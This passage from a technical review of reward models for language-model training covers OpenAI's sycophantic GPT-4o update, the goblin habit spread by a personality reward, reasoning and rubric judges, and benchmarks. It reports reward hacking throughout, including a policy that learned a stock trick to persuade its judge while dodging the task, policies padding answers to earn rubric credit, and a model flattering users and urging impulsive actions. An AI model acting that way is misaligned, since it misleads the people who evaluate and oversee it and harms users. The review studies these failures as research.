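reWordBench takes the pairs from RewardBench and alters them in ways that shouldn't change the winner, for instance by paraphrasing, adding typing errors or appending irrelevant code. (The original wasn't public, so the team rebuilt it from its description.) The top row is the most interesting one. Held-out pairs contain the same accidental patterns as the training pairs, so a reward model that relies on those patterns loses nothing there. Anyone who checked only that figure would have ranked Crome last.

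The gains were smaller for conventional reward models, which score each answer separately. Crome averaged 85.5 percent on RewardBench against RRM's 83.5, but it did worse than RRM on the hard chat questions. Some of the improvement depends on the model that does the rewriting. When the open model Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2.

The rewrites sometimes change more than one quality. To make the winning answer less clear, Gemini deleted the sentence about trapped heat and the example of deforestation, which also made the answer shorter and less complete. The automated check still passed the rewrite. The winning answer also says that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. Crome treats this answer as the accurate version, so it can't correct an error that the labellers and the rewriting model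 both missed.

On harmful requests, choosing from more candidate answers led to more harmful choices, even with Crome. An ordinary reward model chose a harmful answer to 32.8 percent of these requests with best-of-2 and 42.1 percent with best-of-32. With Crome, the rate rose less, from 32.2 to 39.4 percent.

Newer work suggests that gaps like these are common. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking and found severe failures on some kinds. Its remedy requires no retraining. It finds the directions in which a reward model's internal features differ between hacked and good answers, then removes the part of the last layer's weights that lies along those directions. This worked better than fine-tuning in the paper's tests, but it needs examples of each kind of hack, so someone must first know which hacks to look for.

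### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an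 early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the feedback reward from that of the other changes.

A simple calculation shows why a modest change in weights could matter so much. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.3 and raises the feedback reward by 0.5. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.14. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.02. Though this increase is tiny, training now encourages flattery instead of discouraging it.

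Thumbs-up data brings raters' tastes into training especially directly, because the person giving the rating is the person being flattered. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include the data at all. The data is still informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong.

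The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and thumbs-up ratings were also part of the new reward. A policy that has learned to win approval by flattering people will do well on any test that counts approval. A mathematics or coding benchmark would also have missed the problem, because a flattering answer can still be correct. The damage also builds up over many conversations. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

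People who had spent hours talking to the model did sense that something was wrong. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good.

### The goblins

The second incident was much less serious, but OpenAI traced its origins further. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases didn't seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became far more common with GPT-5.4. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) explains what the company found.

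ChatGPT then offered users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin". The word was nearly 80 times as common per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from a trained reward model or an LLM judge. Either way, it had to recognise playful language, and a goblin in a metaphor is easy to produce and a reliable sign of playfulness.

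That explains the Nerdy responses, but the habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, although only the Nerdy responses earned the reward. The same weights produce every personality, so what a policy learns under one prompt can carry over to others.

OpenAI suspects that the goblins also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. If some highly rewarded outputs contain goblins, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to write more goblins, which can then end up in later training data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data could therefore have fed such a loop, but the search doesn't show how much of the spread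 the loop caused.

No evaluation score dropped and no training metric jumped. A benchmark grades answers one at a time, and a single goblin is harmless, even charming. The problem was how often the word appeared across millions of conversations, and that its use grew from one model to the next. Testing the reward in its intended setting might not have helped either, since a goblin may well make a playful answer more playful. A simple comparison exposed the reward, but somebody first had to know which words to search for. They learned that from users and from a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and asked for them to be included in the check.

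OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its Codex prompt to keep them out.

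## Do reward models judge better when they reason, score steps or follow written criteria?

An ordinary reward model computes its score in a single pass. It can't work through an argument before judging it, and its score doesn't show whether accuracy or an irrelevant feature earned the reward. Researchers have tried three main alternatives. Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, some score each step of a solution, and some check an answer against written criteria. Each can improve on a single overall score, but usually takes considerably more computation or preparation. Policies have also learned to exploit judges that reason and judges that follow criteria.

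### How a written judgement becomes a number

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score, but a language model produces text. In *Generative Verifiers*, a Google DeepMind paper, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) got a score by giving a language model a maths problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its next token. They trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction on solutions labelled right or wrong, so it didn't need a new final layer.

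This version did about as well as a standard reward model trained to classify solutions, or slightly better. Performance improved more when the model checked the solution line by line before answering the question. A reward model that writes out a judgement like this is called a generative reward model. Because its text is sampled, two checks of the same solution can reach different verdicts. The team therefore sampled 32 checks and averaged the probability of "Yes".

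In one of the paper's examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20 percent discount. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A standard reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative one calculated that the bundle costs $16 and gave the solution 0.0015. For a solution to a harder algebra problem that contained a simplification error, the standard model gave 0.827 and the generative one 0.438. The generative model still leaned correctly towards "No", but only narrowly, so many of its 32 checks must have missed the error.

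Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used for training. The team showed it a correct solution for comparison, which made errors easier to find, and discarded the checks that reached the wrong verdict. Filtering by verdict alone would have kept a lot of bad reasoning, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time.

The table shows how well Gemma 2 reward models with 9 billion parameters, trained only on grade-school problems, chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to other kinds of problems.

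| Subject | Single solution | Best-of-n, standard reward model | Best-of-n, written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from using any reward model at all. Written checks add 0.5 to 3.5 points, with the largest gains on the subjects furthest from the training problems.

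On competition mathematics, the generative model matched the standard one's best-of-32 result with only five solutions. However, judging those five requires 160 written checks, 32 for each solution, while the standard reward model computes 32 scores.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters read the two answers in a preference pair, reason about them in writing and name the better one. They then trained the model with DPO on its own judgements, using reasoning that led to the correct label as the preferred text and reasoning that led to the wrong label as the rejected text.

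After training on general instructions, the reasoning model picked the right answer in 73.9 percent of held-out pairs from the same dataset, no better than a standard reward model. On RewardBench, whose prompts were unfamiliar, it reached 81.9 percent, against 78.9 percent for the best trained model that gave its verdict without reasoning. The contrast was much sharper when the training data consisted of mathematics, code and logic:

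| Model | Held-out pairs from the training dataset | RewardBench reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 as a judge, untrained | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Standard Bradley-Terry reward model | about 94% | below 50% |
| Trained to reason before judging | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The standard model was the most accurate on familiar pairs but did worse than guessing on new ones, presumably because it had learned patterns specific to its training data. The reasoning model scored about 4 points lower than the standard model on familiar pairs and kept most of its accuracy on new ones.

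Reasoning alone doesn't remove a bias. In one example, a prompt asked for two ocean animals, and one answer named two while the other named three. The untrained judge reasoned at length and chose the list of three for its extra detail. After training, the judge's reasoning took into account that the user had asked for two.

The source of the reasoning also mattered. Fine-tuning the model only on its own correct judgements barely improved it. Mahan and colleagues also trained it on explanations written by a model that had been given the right verdict. This worked well on familiar pairs but left the model less accurate on RewardBench than before training. They suspect that such explanations differ too much from what the model would write itself.

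### Buying accuracy with computation

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score every time, but a generative one can reach different judgements on repeated runs, so they can be combined by majority vote. Mahan and colleagues found that a vote over 32 judgements raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the training data and the test.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model to benefit from repeated judging. Their DeepSeek-GRM, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, first writes principles suited to the prompt, then criticises each answer against them and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of +1 when it gave the best answer the highest mark and −1 otherwise. The system combines several judgements by adding up each answer's marks. If three judgements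 give answer A marks of 7, 6 and 8, and answer B marks of 7, 7 and 6, the first is a tie and the second favours B, but A wins by 21 to 20.

The team also trained a second reward model to predict whether a written judgement was correct, and used it to discard the less promising half before adding up the marks. The table gives average scores across four sets of reward-model tests. For comparison, it includes a generative judge that the team trained on compatible data to pick the better of two answers:

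| Judgements per prompt | Pairwise judge | DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek-GRM, best half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | – | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Eight judgements gave most of the benefit of repeated sampling. On RewardBench, adding up 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version. Sampling judgements in parallel keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the total computation.

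Like a larger ensemble, more votes average out slips that vary from one judgement to the next, but not errors that the judgements share.

A standard reward model trained on compatible data averaged 68.6 on the same tests. It beat DeepSeek-GRM on tasks with checkable answers, scoring 66.7 against 63.2 even when DeepSeek-GRM had 32 judgements and the filter. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek think their model needs stronger reasoning to check answers to these tasks thoroughly. But on RMB, a broader benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the standard model scored 57.9 against DeepSeek-GRM's 70.3.

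Newer models still judge better when they think or take a majority vote, but neither makes them reliable. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) measured how well judges rank answers by how closely the answers follow instructions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 0.270 overall. It scored 0.253 with its thinking mode off and 0.304 with a majority vote over seven judgements.

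Reasoning is slow, which is a serious obstacle because a training run can need millions of scores. NVIDIA researchers whose work appears below measured less than 0.1 seconds per task for reward models that give an immediate score and more than 10 seconds for ones that reason. Two methods from 2026 are designed to reduce this gap. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a single network that can give a quick score or switch to written reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses the written reasoning into sequences of internal vectors, so the model doesn't have to generate every word.

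### Training a policy against a reasoning judge

Judging existing answers better doesn't guarantee a better policy, because training produces new answers chosen for their high scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the gold-and-proxy design that Gao and colleagues introduced. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The team used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges, only some of which reasoned, and then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

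Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually earned high marks from that judge but poor ones from the gold judge. Using a larger judge delayed this, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept earning higher marks from the gold judge. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing answers didn't predict this difference. The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement, which was lower than the 87.8 scored by the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion.

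The best-scoring policy, trained from Llama 3.1, had raised its marks by learning a stock way to avoid the task and persuade the judge that it deserved a high mark. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found that it did this consistently. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. In the creative-writing part, this policy scored 89.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent, although the policy had only 8 billion parameters and often didn't do what the user asked.

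The successful reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. When the team trained reasoning judges without that imitation, their policies again scored well with the training judge and badly with the gold one. A judge that imitates another's reasoning probably also learns to make the same mistakes, so responses that exploit those mistakes score well with both. If so, the gold scores overstate how much reasoning improved quality.

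This problem also affects the paper's result on reasoning effort. Policies trained with judges that wrote about 980 tokens per judgement got higher marks from the gold judge than policies trained with judges that wrote 200 or 43. But the gold judge could be fooled, so the higher marks don't show that the policies improved.

The judges also needed a lot of compute. The team used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Judges that compared answers in pairs took roughly six times as long.

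### Rewarding steps

In a long solution, it is also hard to decide which parts deserve the reward. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution, so if the last line is wrong, training makes every earlier line less likely too. A process reward model scores each step.

Early process reward models learned from human labels on individual steps, which are too expensive to collect at scale. An automatic alternative is to stop after a step, have a language model finish the solution many times, and count how often it reaches the known answer. If 16 of 20 attempts succeed, the chance of success from that step is about 0.8. But by 2024, using these scores in reinforcement learning had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 percent over outcome rewards.

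Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the reward for a step should be the change it makes to the chance of success. The model that finishes the solutions is called the prover. Suppose a policy writes three steps for Tim's cable problem:

| Step | Prover's chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.50 | – |
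| 1. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $20 together. | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 2. With 20 percent off, they cost $16. | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 3. Netflix brings this to $28, so he saves $32. | 0 | −0.90 |

An outcome reward gives the whole solution zero. Rewarding progress credits the two sound steps and penalises the addition error. Using the chance of success itself as the reward would give step 2 more than step 1 (0.90 against 0.80) because step 2 started from a better position, even though step 1 did more to solve the problem.

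A policy can also exploit the chance of success as a reward, because each step inherits it from the steps before. If the policy restates the question after step 2, the chance stays at 0.90 and the policy collects another 0.90 in reward. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies with such scores from a strong prover, the policies learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A restatement earns zero for progress. The progress scores also add up to the final outcome minus the starting chance, here 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, so a policy can't raise the total by adding empty steps.

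The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The policy being trained is no use as its own prover in reinforcement learning, because policy-gradient training already favours steps that raise the policy's chance of success.

One way to get a suitable prover is to let a model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a good step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3:

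| Attempts (K) | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With four attempts the step stands out twice as clearly as with one, but with 32 it barely stands out. Four attempts also worked best in the paper's tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

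To avoid running the prover at every step, the team trained process reward models to predict progress. They first used these models to guide a search, which extends several partial solutions by one step, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. Suppose one partial solution's chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.55 while another's rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by the current chance alone favours the first. Adding progress, the change in that chance, gives 0.50 for the first and 0.70 for the second, so the search favours the solution that is improving.

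On competition mathematics, this search was over 8 percent more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing with an outcome reward model. It was also more compute-efficient at the same accuracy, by 1.5 to 5 times according to the paper's abstract and 5 to 10 times according to its detailed results. In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress as well as outcomes improved accuracy by about 7 percent, and it matched the accuracy of outcome rewards alone with about a sixth of the training samples. Policies trained this way also solved hard problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

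All of these experiments used problems with known answers, which were needed to count the prover's successes. The models were also small by today's standards. The method can make better use of a verifiable reward, but it can't create one for an essay or medical advice.

### Written criteria

A rubric breaks quality into smaller questions that a judge can answer one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI paper, used a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. A language model wrote each rubric with a reference answer in front of it. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade answers, then decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

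reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. If a rubric has one of each, the weights total 2.9, so an answer that misses only the optional criterion scores 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 and one that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. That second score could be far too high if the missing advice was to call an ambulance. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights hard to tune, and got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10.

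They trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The main test was HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The results below come from training on prompts from HealthBench itself and testing on 1,000 held-out ones:

| What the judge had besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
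| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. So part of the benefit often credited to rubrics comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

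Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards, which are in effect rubrics with a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either type of reward alone.

### Criteria taken from human feedback

People who review an answer often explain what they liked, but a preference pair does not include that explanation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recovered it from about 41,000 examples with written comments in *RLBFF* ("reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback"). A language model turned each comment into principles with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the passage that supported each one.

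The NVIDIA team removed principles that an answer only partly met, and kept a principle only if every other annotator had mentioned something similar. These filters reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 once the team merged the annotators' different wordings. When volunteers checked a sample against the original comments, the majority agreed with the extracted principle 88.9 percent of the time.

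The resulting reward model reads a prompt, an answer and one principle, and its reward is

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is log 9, or 2.2. Equal probabilities give zero. The zero point therefore has a meaning, unlike that of a Bradley-Terry score, and a user can change what the model rewards by changing the principle. The team trained a version that answers immediately and another that reasons first:

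| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, similar data | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Principles, immediate answer | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Principles, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether an answer is correct, and reasoning helped on both. PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues built, also covers qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. The reasoning model did worse on it than both the model that answered immediately and the Bradley-Terry model. The team suggests that models trained to reason about mathematics and code pay too much attention to correctness when they judge other things. The reasoning model and the one that answered immediately also started from different base models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them.

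The testers gave the principle models a principle suited to each category of question. When the immediate version had to use "accuracy of information" for every category, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, only 2 points above the Bradley-Terry model. Much of its advantage on that test therefore came from the tailored principles.

Training Qwen3-32B with the reasoning version as its reward model raised its score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6 percent. An LLM also scores the answers on that benchmark, and this judge could share some of the reward model's preferences.

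### How policies exploit a rubric

A rubric makes the reward easier to interpret, but a policy can still increase its reward without writing a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), another Scale AI paper, separates two ways this happens. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something that matters.

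They trained Qwen2.5 policies on medical and scientific prompts, with either GPT-4o mini as a weak judge or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the policy had newly earned credit for and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

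| Training judge and subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only 10.3 percent of medical criteria. The figures in the table are much higher because they cover only new credits, and because training reinforces whatever earns credit, even when the credit is wrong. The same rise occurred with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

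The cases where a judge wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited an answer that supplied only some of the things a criterion asked for, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

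That similarity makes combining judges a less promising fix. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges together as the reward while keeping the rubric fixed, but this can't help much where all the judges are lenient in the same places.

The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became once the rubric was removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak. It can't reveal a bad rubric because it only tests how well the policy has absorbed the one it was given.

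A stronger judge wrongly credits answers far less often, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the rubrics. Without rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

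The content of the rubrics may explain why. About 90 percent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer could go wrong. A policy can meet the criteria for including things by writing more. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

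The stronger judge lessened the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. But even in the best run, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without rubrics. The team ran each setup once, and its panel consisted of models, not doctors or scientists. The team also didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so it showed only a correlation between one-sided rubrics and lower quality.

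These results weaken the earlier evidence for rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained with GPT-4o mini, the weak judge in the newer experiments, and measured most of their gains on HealthBench, where about three quarters of the rubric weight also rewards answers for what they include. In the 2026 experiments, the medical policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench to the end, even though judges without rubrics preferred the original model. HealthBench scores can therefore rise while answers get worse. However, on a multiple-choice science test, the 2025 policies also scored up to 7 percent higher than policies trained with a direct mark, which is harder to explain by padding.

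Policies don't exploit every flaw in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and testing whether a policy learns to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, reports that in such tests policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less closely related to the task took longer to find. An auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which a bias was exploited, so reading what a policy writes during training can catch problems that don't show up in its reward.

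Mahmoud and colleagues propose addressing gaps in the rubric by giving more weight to criteria about what to avoid, adding new ones for specific failures, and revising rubrics as the policy changes. But a criterion such as "contains no unsupported claims" requires a judge that can recognise an unsupported claim, which is much harder than noticing whether an answer mentions a side effect.

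## How can a reward model be tested before anything is trained on it?

The usual test is accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Developers set aside some labelled pairs, have the reward model score both answers in each, and count how often the preferred answer scores higher. This takes far less compute than training a policy and evaluating it.

A reward model's rate of agreement with human preference labels is hard to interpret, because people disagree on so many pairs of answers that no model could match every label. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The best scorer, an ensemble of LLM judges, matched 68.6 percent of the votes, and the best conventional reward model matched 66.6 percent. Each vote came from one person, and the team didn't measure how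 often a second voter would have agreed, so those figures could be close to the highest achievable score or well below it.

Dropping contested pairs raises the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had at least three people judge each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three closest judgements and discarded the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart. The remaining judgements agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But that figure covers only the pairs they kept, and high accuracy on those pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on contested ones.

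### A harder benchmark

Held-out pairs share the accidental patterns of the training data, so developers also use benchmarks with different prompts. The best known is *RewardBench* (2024), a set of answer pairs used in several of the experiments above. By 2025 the best models scored above 95 percent, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA pointed out that some items contained clues to which answer was the chosen one. In the maths questions, for example, the chosen answers had the result in a box, while the rejected ones had it after the heading "# Answer".

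*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the good one highest, so guessing earns 25 percent instead of 50. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models.

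| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the losing answers | Best score listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is wrong | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should decline | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | They drift off the question | 98.4 |
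| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right | 90.6 |

The labels vary in reliability. A program checked whether answers followed the precise instructions, and the team checked every maths item by hand. The factuality labels mostly depend on two language models agreeing, so an error that both models miss can end up in the benchmark.

The ties domain tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as the ranking. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 3, "green" 2 and "brown" 1.5. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". The reward model loses marks for this because a policy trained on its scores would gain more from always saying "red" than from avoiding "brown".

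A Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest average in the 2025 results, 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5, although it did much better than the Skywork model at mathematics (89.8 against 77.6). Newer models have probably passed these scores.

Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from having to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A reward model that picks the better of two answers 90 percent of the time would rank the best answer above three others only 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

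### Do the scores predict what happens in training?

Scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well reward models choose answers in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one language model on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their choices.

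The results with PPO were different. The team used 17 reward models to train the same policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly 60, so within that range the benchmark was little help in choosing one. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had been built from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the policy, barely improved it. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. The benchmark is useful for rejecting low-scoring reward models, but a high score is not enough to justify using one.

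Frick and colleagues asked people to judge the trained policies. They had nine highly rated reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and a randomly chosen answer became the rejected one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on each reward model's set of pairs and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models through Chatbot Arena.

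| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, gave no improvement. Even the best gain was modest, since a 38-point lead over the original model means winning about 55 percent of comparisons.

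Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with these results. The best predictor was plain accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. How well a reward model reproduced the overall ranking of 20 chatbots barely predicted the results.

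The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the highest correlation among the many measures the team tried. DPO used the reward models only to label a fixed set of answers, so the policies could not search for the reward models' errors during training.

Wang and colleagues did train with a policy-gradient method, and their results show how misleading a ranking can be:

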